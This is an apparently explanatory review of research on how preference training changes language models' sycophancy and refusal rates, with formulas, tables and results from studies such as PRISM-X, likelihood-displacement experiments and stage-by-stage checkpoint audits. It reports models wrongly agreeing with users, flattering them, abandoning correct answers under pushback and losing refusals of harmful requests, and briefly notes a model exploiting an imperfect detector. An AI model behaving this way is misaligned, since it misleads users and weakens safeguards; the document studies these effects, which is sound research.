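Strong optimisation can shift behaviour in the opposite direction from the one the average scores suggest, because the exponential gives so much weight to a few very high scores. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Every agreeing answer scores 1. Corrections score 0 in 95% of cases and 4 in the other 5%, so their average is only 0.2. At $\beta = 2$, agreement rises to about 56%, as the averages suggest. Under stronger optimisation, it falls to about 42% at $\beta = 1$ and 5% at $\beta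 = 0.5$, because the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the other answers. A few highly rewarded sycophantic answers can likewise outweigh many decent corrections.

The theorem describes the end point of ideal training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a related formula for a single training step, known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. For any trait that one can read off the text of an answer, the change in its average level is

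$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is the trait score and $\omega$ is an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a suggested answer from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of these suggestions were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. During training, agreeing with the user had often been an easy way to earn the reward.

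The covariance estimate closely tracked the measured change in sycophancy. However, computing $\omega$ requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the method can only account for a change after it has happened, not forecast it from the reward alone.

### How rater bias becomes a reward gap

The reward gap has to come from somewhere, and in preference training it comes from the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that what matters is how raters judge mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each such pair, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average them over the starting model's answers:

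$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data to learn them perfectly, $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. A positive value means weak optimisation will increase sycophancy on that prompt.

The overall win rate of agreeing answers over corrections doesn't determine whether weak optimisation makes a model more or less sycophantic. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of these comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09 because the heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak optimisation would therefore make the model slightly less sycophantic.

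Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers where $B(x)$ is positive (0.32) but the best-fitting reward model still scores agreement lower on average. They also prove that the reward model's average score gap between agreeing and other answers has the same sign as $B(x)$ when the bias is large enough compared with the model's error on mixed pairs.

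Raters may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They don't test this, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that votes on Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own prompts, favour agreement with invalid claims far more than the HH-RLHF labels do. This fits the conjecture, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

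### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions modified to include a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

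Agreeing with the user had a higher average reward than correcting them on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. Correction had the higher average reward on the rest, so whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how many prompts favour each response, how large the reward gaps are, and how undecided the language model is between the two.

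Besides making the model agree more, telling it to support the user probably also makes it sound more encouraging and hedge less. The researchers didn't control for length or the intensity of the sentiment, so part of the measured gap could come from a preference for that style.

They then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-$N$ sampling. In this method the model writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward, with no further training. The theorem has a close counterpart:

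$$\text{change in average } g = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U$ is an answer's reward rank, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Raising $U$ to a power concentrates the weight on top-ranked answers, much as a small $\beta$ does. This formula describes what the procedure actually does, whereas the RLHF formula assumes that training reaches its ideal solution.

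As $N$ grew, a Llama 3 model became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, which makes the result more convincing. They also found more sycophancy in a version trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, than in the starting model. This comparison supports the theory only weakly because it involves a single pair of checkpoints.

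### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\mathrm{corrected}} = r - \lambda(x)\,g(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

The penalty on agreement is zero if the reward already favours correction. Otherwise it is just large enough to return agreement to its starting rate. Training with the corrected reward produces the model closest to ordinary RLHF's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. The penalty changes how probability is split between agreeing and correcting answers but keeps the proportions within each group the same as under ordinary RLHF. For example, a preference for clear, friendly corrections over curt ones would remain unchanged.

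Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of compute, and the values might not generalise to new prompts, so the paper also derives a version with one penalty for all false-belief prompts. Both versions need a detector to identify when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the mistake. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

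Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling. No one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would.

### Applying the theorem to refusals

Shapira and colleagues don't discuss refusals, so the application that follows is this text's own. Let $g$ be 1 when a model refuses a harmful request, and suppose for simplicity that all refusals of that request have one reward and all compliant answers another. If refusals score lower by $\Delta$, and the model starts out refusing with probability $q$, the refusal rate after ideal training is

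$$q' = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

The results depend heavily on the starting point:

| Reward gap | Starting at 80% refusal | Starting at 99% refusal |
|---|---|---|
| $2\beta$ in favour of refusing | 97% | 99.9% |
| $\beta$ in favour of refusing | 92% | 99.6% |
| None | 80% | 99% |
| $\beta$ against refusing | 60% | 97% |
| $2\beta$ against refusing | 35% | 93% |

If a model almost always refuses, its refusal rate falls by far fewer percentage points. But in the last row its compliance rate rises about sevenfold, from 1% to about 7%, and someone who can send the same request many times would notice. If raters reward refusals, as in the safety datasets, the refusal rate rises instead.

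A model with an overall refusal rate of 80% might refuse each of 100 harmful requests 80% of the time, or it might always refuse 80 of them and never refuse the other 20. In the second case, $p(1-p)$ is zero for every prompt, so the theorem predicts no change. The overall rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so a developer would have to sample many answers to each prompt to apply the theorem.

A preference for style alone can weaken safety filtering in a model whose refusals are cold. Suppose a reward model gives one point for warmth and nothing else, and 80% of a model's compliant answers are warm but only 20% of its refusals are. At $\beta = 1$, preference training then lowers a refusal rate of 80% to about 69%. If the refusals had been warm as often as the compliant answers, the rate would have stayed the same. Teaching the model to refuse warmly before preference training should therefore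 limit the drop.

The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size. Movva and colleagues estimate that refusals win about 35% of comparisons on Arena, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.6 if all pairs are treated alike. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, that gap is about $6\beta$, and training that reached the ideal solution would cut an 80% refusal rate to under 1%. Actual training stops well short of that solution and covers many requests where refusing is not at issue.

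### Side effects on other prompts

The theorem also assumes that training on one prompt has no effect on the others. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, and *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows how much this sharing matters for refusals.

The experiment started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and used copies that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web text during that stretch, and another on text about safety, with harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. After identical SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests at almost the same rate. Both then went through DPO on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset aimed at helpfulness.

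Averaged over three tests of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the copy that had ended on web text and 24.0 points for the copy that had ended on safety text. The web-text copy's drop ranged from 11.7 points on AdvBench to 51.9 on the unsafe half of XSTest. The safety text also helped when Lu and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with human votes from Chatbot Arena.

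Lu and colleagues also trained the same two SFT models by reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the other, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. A per-prompt theory can't easily explain these losses, because no reward depended on how the model answered a harmful request. It could perhaps explain the losses after training on UltraFeedback, which might contain some comparisons that penalise refusing.

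So removing pairs about harmful requests from the data doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its refusals. Similar scores after SFT also don't guarantee similar losses later. Safety text gave little protection if other text followed it, and the benefit shrank to about half a point when Lu and colleagues added the same amount to a model that had already trained on four trillion tokens. The protected model kept more refusals but also refused more harmless requests. Scores from a separate harm classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two copies, so the extra refusals may not have prevented much harm.

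### When DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answer

In all of these cases, refusals fall because the reward favours something else. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals can fall even when developers train a model specifically to refuse.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the change in the chosen answer's log-probability and the change in the rejected answer's, so the loss can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 40%, and training lowers the chosen answer to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The loss has fallen because the chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but the total probability of all other answers has risen from 20% to 78%.

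The average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even when training succeeds. Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as rewordings of the chosen one, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers.

The simplest experiment used a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its largest drop, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. "Yes" had gained about 40 percentage points after five training steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front of it. The effect would matter more if training stopped while "Yes" was still likely.

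### Why similar pairs cause it

A language model represents each possible next word as a vector and scores the word by how well its vector lines up with the model's representation of the text so far. DPO pushes that representation in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction removes much of what they have in common, which for "No" and "Never" presumably includes much of their negative meaning. Razin and colleagues found that the remaining direction pointed mostly away from the chosen word's own vector, so words with quite different meanings could become more likely.

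Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give a complementary account in terms of gradients. Let $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ be the directions in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers. After one small DPO step, the chosen answer's probability changes in proportion to

$$\|\nabla_w\|^2 - \nabla_w \cdot \nabla_l$$

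The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen answer. The second comes from lowering the probability of the rejected answer, which also lowers that of the chosen one to the extent that their gradients overlap. If the overlap is large enough, the chosen answer becomes less likely overall.

Jian and colleagues also argue that the lost probability goes mainly to whichever answer the model already finds most likely. That answer did become more likely in their arithmetic experiment, but so did the chosen answers, so the experiment doesn't test the case where the chosen answers become less likely. The claim also doesn't fit well with Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, where the most likely answer was presumably a refusal for most prompts. Refusals tend to resemble each other, so making one less likely may make many others less likely too.

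For whole answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over all the positions in the chosen and rejected answers:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the likelihood of the chosen answers fell. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other was almost no help in predicting displacement.

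### Training to refuse, and refusing less

For the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one of the two was a refusal, they marked it as the preferred answer. If both were refusals or neither was, a general reward model chose the preferred answer.

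After one pass of DPO over 85% of the prompts, Llama's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. Nothing in the data favoured complying over refusing, and the researchers made no attempt to preserve helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the result.

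The preference pairs themselves can cause unwanted shifts in refusals. The models already refused so often that more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, and training then made one refusal more likely and a very similar one less likely. Training separately on pairs of two non-refusals caused the same problem.

These training runs were fairly aggressive. For each model, the researchers tried five learning rates and used the highest one at which the loss still fell. Each run made only about a dozen updates, because it passed once over a small set of prompts. A gentler run might do less damage, but the results show that a falling loss doesn't guarantee safety.

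The main remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. The adjustment matters because the raw score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer. The refusal rate then rose above its starting point, so the improvement didn't come only from training on less data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the share was larger.

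Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen answer's probability, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Training instead on pairs of one human-labelled refusal and one human-labelled non-refusal, drawn from a mix of other models, made the chosen answers more likely and kept refusals from dropping. The filter mostly selects pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so discarding all other pairs would probably bring much of the benefit.

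### Later tests

Displacement has appeared again in safety training, but it doesn't always reduce refusals. *Suan* (2026) reports that the likelihood of preferred answers fell markedly when Gemma 2 was trained with DPO and with SafeDPO, a variant designed for safety. Preference training still made the models in that study markedly more resistant to adversarial prompts. The paper's own method, which limits drift from the reference model, avoided the fall in likelihood.

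*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) studied safety training in Hausa, using pairs that set a refusal against a compliant answer. DPO kept refusals of harmful prompts at 100% and cut refusals of harmless ones to 11%, as Razin and colleagues' account would predict for clearly distinct pairs. However, the quality of the language fell sharply. After SFT alone, 32–45% of answers to harmful prompts were of high or medium quality, while after DPO 94–95% of the refusals were of low quality. The paper attributes this to the loss, which rewards preferring one answer to another but does not reward fluent Hausa.

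DPO can also fail to change behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests, none of which worked. In one, the model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, yet refused none of 16 held-out prompts when it generated its own responses. The paper attributes this to a strong initial tendency to comply and a small dataset. Sixteen prompts are too few to measure a refusal rate precisely, but they are enough to show that a model can rank the pairs correctly and still not refuse.

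Even when training includes an SFT term and the chosen answers stay likely, a model can get much worse at a task the preference data doesn't cover. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with an SFT term and a length-normalised version of DPO. The likelihood of the chosen answers stayed about flat, and over 96% of the growth in the margin between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. Accuracy fell by 30 points on sorting queries into categories, which the preference data didn't cover, but another task outside the data was almost unaffected. Yuan didn't test refusals, and the cause of the drop is unclear because there was no run without the SFT term.

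## Changes in tone, length, warmth and agreement

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ratings from people in the PRISM dataset, then had the same people talk to the models. The fine-tuned models wrote longer replies, agreed with people more and behaved more like friends, and people liked them better. The experiment didn't test whether this made the models less accurate or less careful.

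### Asking the original raters

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' answers for the PRISM dataset. Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already preference-tuned. They trained one version with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled ratings. For a personalised version, they also trained a short numerical profile of each rater, which the model receives with the prompt.

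Two years later, 530 of the raters, from 52 countries, compared these two versions with the original model and with a Llama model whose system prompt described the rater. The models had neutral labels such as "Model A". In each of four trials, participants wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four replies, and then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating each out of 100. Participants chose the subject of one trial, and the others were on personal values, a controversial topic and emotional wellbeing.

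On average, participants rated the pooled DPO version 4.3 points above the original model and the personalised version 5.8 points above it. The two fine-tuned versions differ by only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit probably came from training on people's preferences in general, not on each person's own.

GPT-5.4 then scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Relationship-seeking means acting as a companion, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity means giving concrete, tailored content, and opinionatedness means being willing to take a clear position. Sycophancy covers excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement.

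| Trait | Change with PRISM fine-tuning | Rating points per extra point of the trait, at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

These shifts are modest. In the conversations on any subject, for example, sycophancy rose from about 2.2 to 2.7. The figures probably overstate the effect of training a little, because they compare the two fine-tuned versions with the original and prompted models together. The prompted model scored lowest on all three traits that rose, which lowers the comparison group's scores.

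The last column comes from a regression that includes all four traits and conversation length. If the associations are causal, multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate of how much each change raised ratings: about 2.2 points for the extra specificity, 1.1 for the sycophancy and 0.7 for the relationship-seeking. People seem to have liked the fine-tuned models mainly because they were more concrete, which is an improvement, but also partly because they were more flattering.

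### How much of the preference is length

First replies averaged 355 characters for the fine-tuned versions, 306 for the original model and 262 for the prompted one. The fine-tuned models wrote more even though the models that supplied the PRISM answers were instructed to stay under 50 words. Perhaps raters still often favoured the longer of several short answers.

Participants had 57% higher odds of choosing a first reply for each extra 100 characters it contained. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the pooled DPO version lost its lead over the original model in first choices, and its odds ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.02. The personalised version kept a small lead. Controlling for length also reduced both versions' leads in the final ratings by a little over 40%, to 2.5 and 3.3 points.

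Like Arena's style control, this adjustment can remove too much. People may also talk longer with a model they already like, which is a further problem for the final ratings.

Sycophancy also built up within conversations. When a person became more agreeable and flattering, the fine-tuned model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic reply predicted a more sycophantic message from the person. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, the simulated users flattered the models far more than people had, but the models became less sycophantic in response. A developer who tests only with simulated users could therefore miss the escalation with real ones.

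### Raters reward agreement, deserved or not

The PRISM-X ratings fit an older result. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a regression on 23 features to predict which of two answers raters chose in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Other things being equal, answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences were more likely to be chosen, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so when a user was wrong, the data rewarded both agreeing with the user and correcting them. The paper also found that reward models, like people, often prefer well-written sycophantic answers.

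Matching a user's beliefs is a fault only if the beliefs are wrong, and much of the raters' preference may be for agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable answer's advantage in HH-RLHF was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 15.1 points for valid claims about the user's own actions or work, but only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. A model could still learn from such data to agree whether or not the user is right, because preference pairs don't label the user's claims as valid or invalid.

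### Agreement before preference training

If raters' taste for agreement were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic at the preference stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three model families whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. They used three tests:

- SycEval asks maths and medical questions, then disputes the model's answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer.
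- A set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues has the user describe their background and beliefs, and measures how often the model takes the user's side.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice, and measures how often the model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Sycophancy score (%) after pretraining → SFT → preference training | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
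|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 66 → 53 → 48 | 78 → 61 → 64 | 59 → 51 → 45 |
| Opinion questions | 71 → 92 → 92 | 72 → 80 → 82 | 72 → 85 → 92 |
| ELEPHANT | 41 → 77 → 74 | 53 → 84 → 88 | 48 → 75 → 74 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. The big increases on opinions and advice came earlier, mostly during SFT.

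The recipe evidently matters, since OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests at the preference stage, while SmolLM3 became more sycophantic on none of them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that sycophancy more than doubled. OLMo 3's increases were far smaller, perhaps partly because the tests differ. OLMo 3 already gave in to SycEval's rebuttals, some of which cite sources, about 60% of the time after SFT, so that rate couldn't have doubled.

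These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the SFT data in these recipes came from stronger chat models that had themselves been through preference training, so it may indirectly reflect raters' tastes. Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data lay further along this direction than the rejected ones, so the data favoured sycophancy even where training on them didn't raise the scores.

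Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because the word covers two behaviours. They gave 13 checkpoints, from five lines of 7–8-billion-parameter models, multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how firmly a model held its answer by its lead over the suggested one, and how much the suggestion moved it by the loss of that lead:

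$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model can only switch to the suggested answer if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the original gap in log-odds between the two answers. Suppose a model gives its own answer 50% and the suggested one 25%, a gap of about 0.7. A push of 2 is enough to change the answer. If further training raises the split to 90% against 3%, the gap becomes 3.4 and the same push is no longer enough. The model now switches less often, even though the user's claim shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

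In the real models, post-training (everything after pretraining) made the typical lead between two and twenty times larger, so the models switched less often without being any less influenced. Every pretrained model already showed this kind of deference, and a professor's claim moved the models more than an unreliable stranger's both before and after post-training.

Models' tendency to abandon an answer when a user objects had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint abandoned them more often than the pretrained model it started from. This tendency was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so preference training can change it in either direction.

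### Agreement in recent chat models

Recent commercial models differ widely in how often they wrongly agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The share of replies that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. It averaged 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it, so models wrongly agreed more often with the people who may most need correction.

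Placing a short profile of the user before the message made all 14 models wrongly agree with the user more often. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. This happened without retraining, so a model's sycophancy depends on what its developer puts in the prompt as well as on its training.

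*SWAY* (2026) also found large differences in sycophancy between models, which depended heavily on the user's wording. On posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, Claude models scored about 0.2 when the user stated a view plainly, while Llama and Mistral scored above 0.6. When the user phrased the view as a forceful command, Claude Opus rose to 0.51, close to Llama's 0.53.

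Scores from different sycophancy tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that the benchmark changes the timing and strength of the user's objection together. It also cites the concern that researchers usually score sycophancy with automated judges that nobody has checked against people's perception of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their judge against human labellers, and it agreed with the majority on 92% of 299 examples.

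### Training a model to be warm

In all these comparisons, tone changes along with many other things. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the tone. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

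The study used supervised fine-tuning. No rater chose between answers, so the results show the effects of learning a warm style, not of preference data.

Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The researchers then compared each one with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors in all four areas, from 4.9 percentage points more on general knowledge to 8.6 more on medicine. The average increase, adjusted for task and model, was 7.4 points. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions, so the average is safer to quote.

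The gap in error rate between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed deference or admiration towards the model. When the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. This gap widened to 12.1 points when the user also made an emotional remark.

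Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on the cause:

- **General damage from fine-tuning.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Length.** The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877. Controlling for this only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.
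- **The training data.** Three of the models also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better.
- **Refusals.** On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals.

The cold models are the most informative check because they had the same amount of training on the same subjects as the warm ones. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes that GPT-4o introduced in the first rewrite would probably have survived into the cold data, yet the cold models didn't show the same decline, so faulty data are an unlikely explanation.

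### Whether the tone itself does the damage

The warmth study is good evidence that training in a warm style can cause errors, but its version of warmth included more than tone. The instructions given to GPT-4o, printed in the preprint, included "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings as well as empathy, reassurance and a relaxed manner. A model could easily generalise from validating feelings to endorsing beliefs, so some of the extra agreement with false beliefs may come from this instruction and not from the friendly wording.

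Validating the user can't easily explain the errors on plain questions, where the user stated no feelings or beliefs. Something else about the warm style must have made those answers worse, but the study doesn't establish what. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warmth often appears where people soften the truth, so a model that learns to be warm may also learn to soften the truth.

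Three of the original models also received a system prompt instructing them to be warm, with no extra training. Accuracy fell again, by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than after fine-tuning. This supports the claim that the warm manner as a whole lowers accuracy, but because the instructions again included validating feelings, it doesn't show which part of that manner is responsible.

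Developers who try to reward kindness can end up rewarding agreement because of how they define kindness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and the social harmony instructions rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with an AI judge applying the instructions. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with instructions that favoured the value and another with instructions that favoured its opposite.

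In all 20 pairs, the copy rewarded for the value wrongly agreed more often, by an average of 3 percentage points and by as much as 6 for supportiveness. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase wrongful agreement. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it. The experiment shows that rewarding agreement in the name of a value such as supportiveness makes a model agree more, but not that rewarding a model only for sounding kind makes it less accurate.

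PRISM-X gives weaker evidence about harm. The pooled DPO version differs from the original model only in its extra training, so that training did change the model's manner. But sycophancy, specificity and length rose together, and Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether the replies were accurate. Their regression shows that people gave more sycophantic conversations higher ratings, but it doesn't show that the sycophancy misled anyone. The stage-by-stage comparisons have the same limit, since each stage of training changes a model in many ways at once.

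None of these experiments found that a warmer tone makes a model refuse less. In PRISM-X, refusals didn't differ significantly between the models, but participants were talking about their values and wellbeing, so harmful requests were probably rare. The AdvBench result is more relevant, though AdvBench may not be sensitive enough. The model that Lu and colleagues trained on general preference data lost far fewer refusals on AdvBench than on XSTest. A model could therefore keep a steady AdvBench score while refusing fewer harmful requests of other kinds.

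The warmth study's training data may also have protected the models' refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included conversations in which ChatGPT had declined a request, and GPT-4o rewrote those replies in a warm style, as it did the others. According to the covariance explanation, a preference for warmth is less likely to reduce refusals that are already warm. The steady refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about a model whose refusals are still curt when preference training begins.

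## Safety scores before and after preference training

Researchers can measure how preference training changes a model's refusals by giving the model the same harmful requests just before and just after that stage. Most companies release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the intermediate checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. In most comparisons of these checkpoints, DPO made the model somewhat less safe but undid only a small part of the safety gain from SFT. Studies of Google's Gemini and of tool-using agents found little or no loss of safety, partly because studies differ in what they count as safe.

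### OLMo 3 stage by stage

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Each checkpoint answered each prompt once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer substantively helped with the request.

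OLMo 3 has two main versions. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated from the published rates and prompt counts with the Wilson formula, which the audit also uses.

| Unsafe rate (%) | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before SFT | 39.0 (34.5–43.6) | 35.4 (32.8–38.2) |
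| Instruct after SFT | 3.0 (1.8–5.0) | 4.8 (3.7–6.2) |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3 (3.5–7.8) | 8.9 (7.4–10.7) |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9 (2.4–6.2) | 9.8 (8.2–11.6) |
| Think after SFT | 8.9 (6.6–12.0) | 13.8 (12.0–15.9) |
| Think after DPO | 12.2 (9.4–15.6) | 18.2 (16.1–20.5) |
| Think, finished | 7.6 (5.4–10.4) | 15.3 (13.4–17.4) |

The unsafe rate rose at the DPO stage in both versions and on both tests. The evidence is strongest on AILuminate, where the Instruct model's rate nearly doubled and the intervals before and after DPO don't overlap. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct model gave about ten more unsafe answers out of 436 after DPO, which could be chance.

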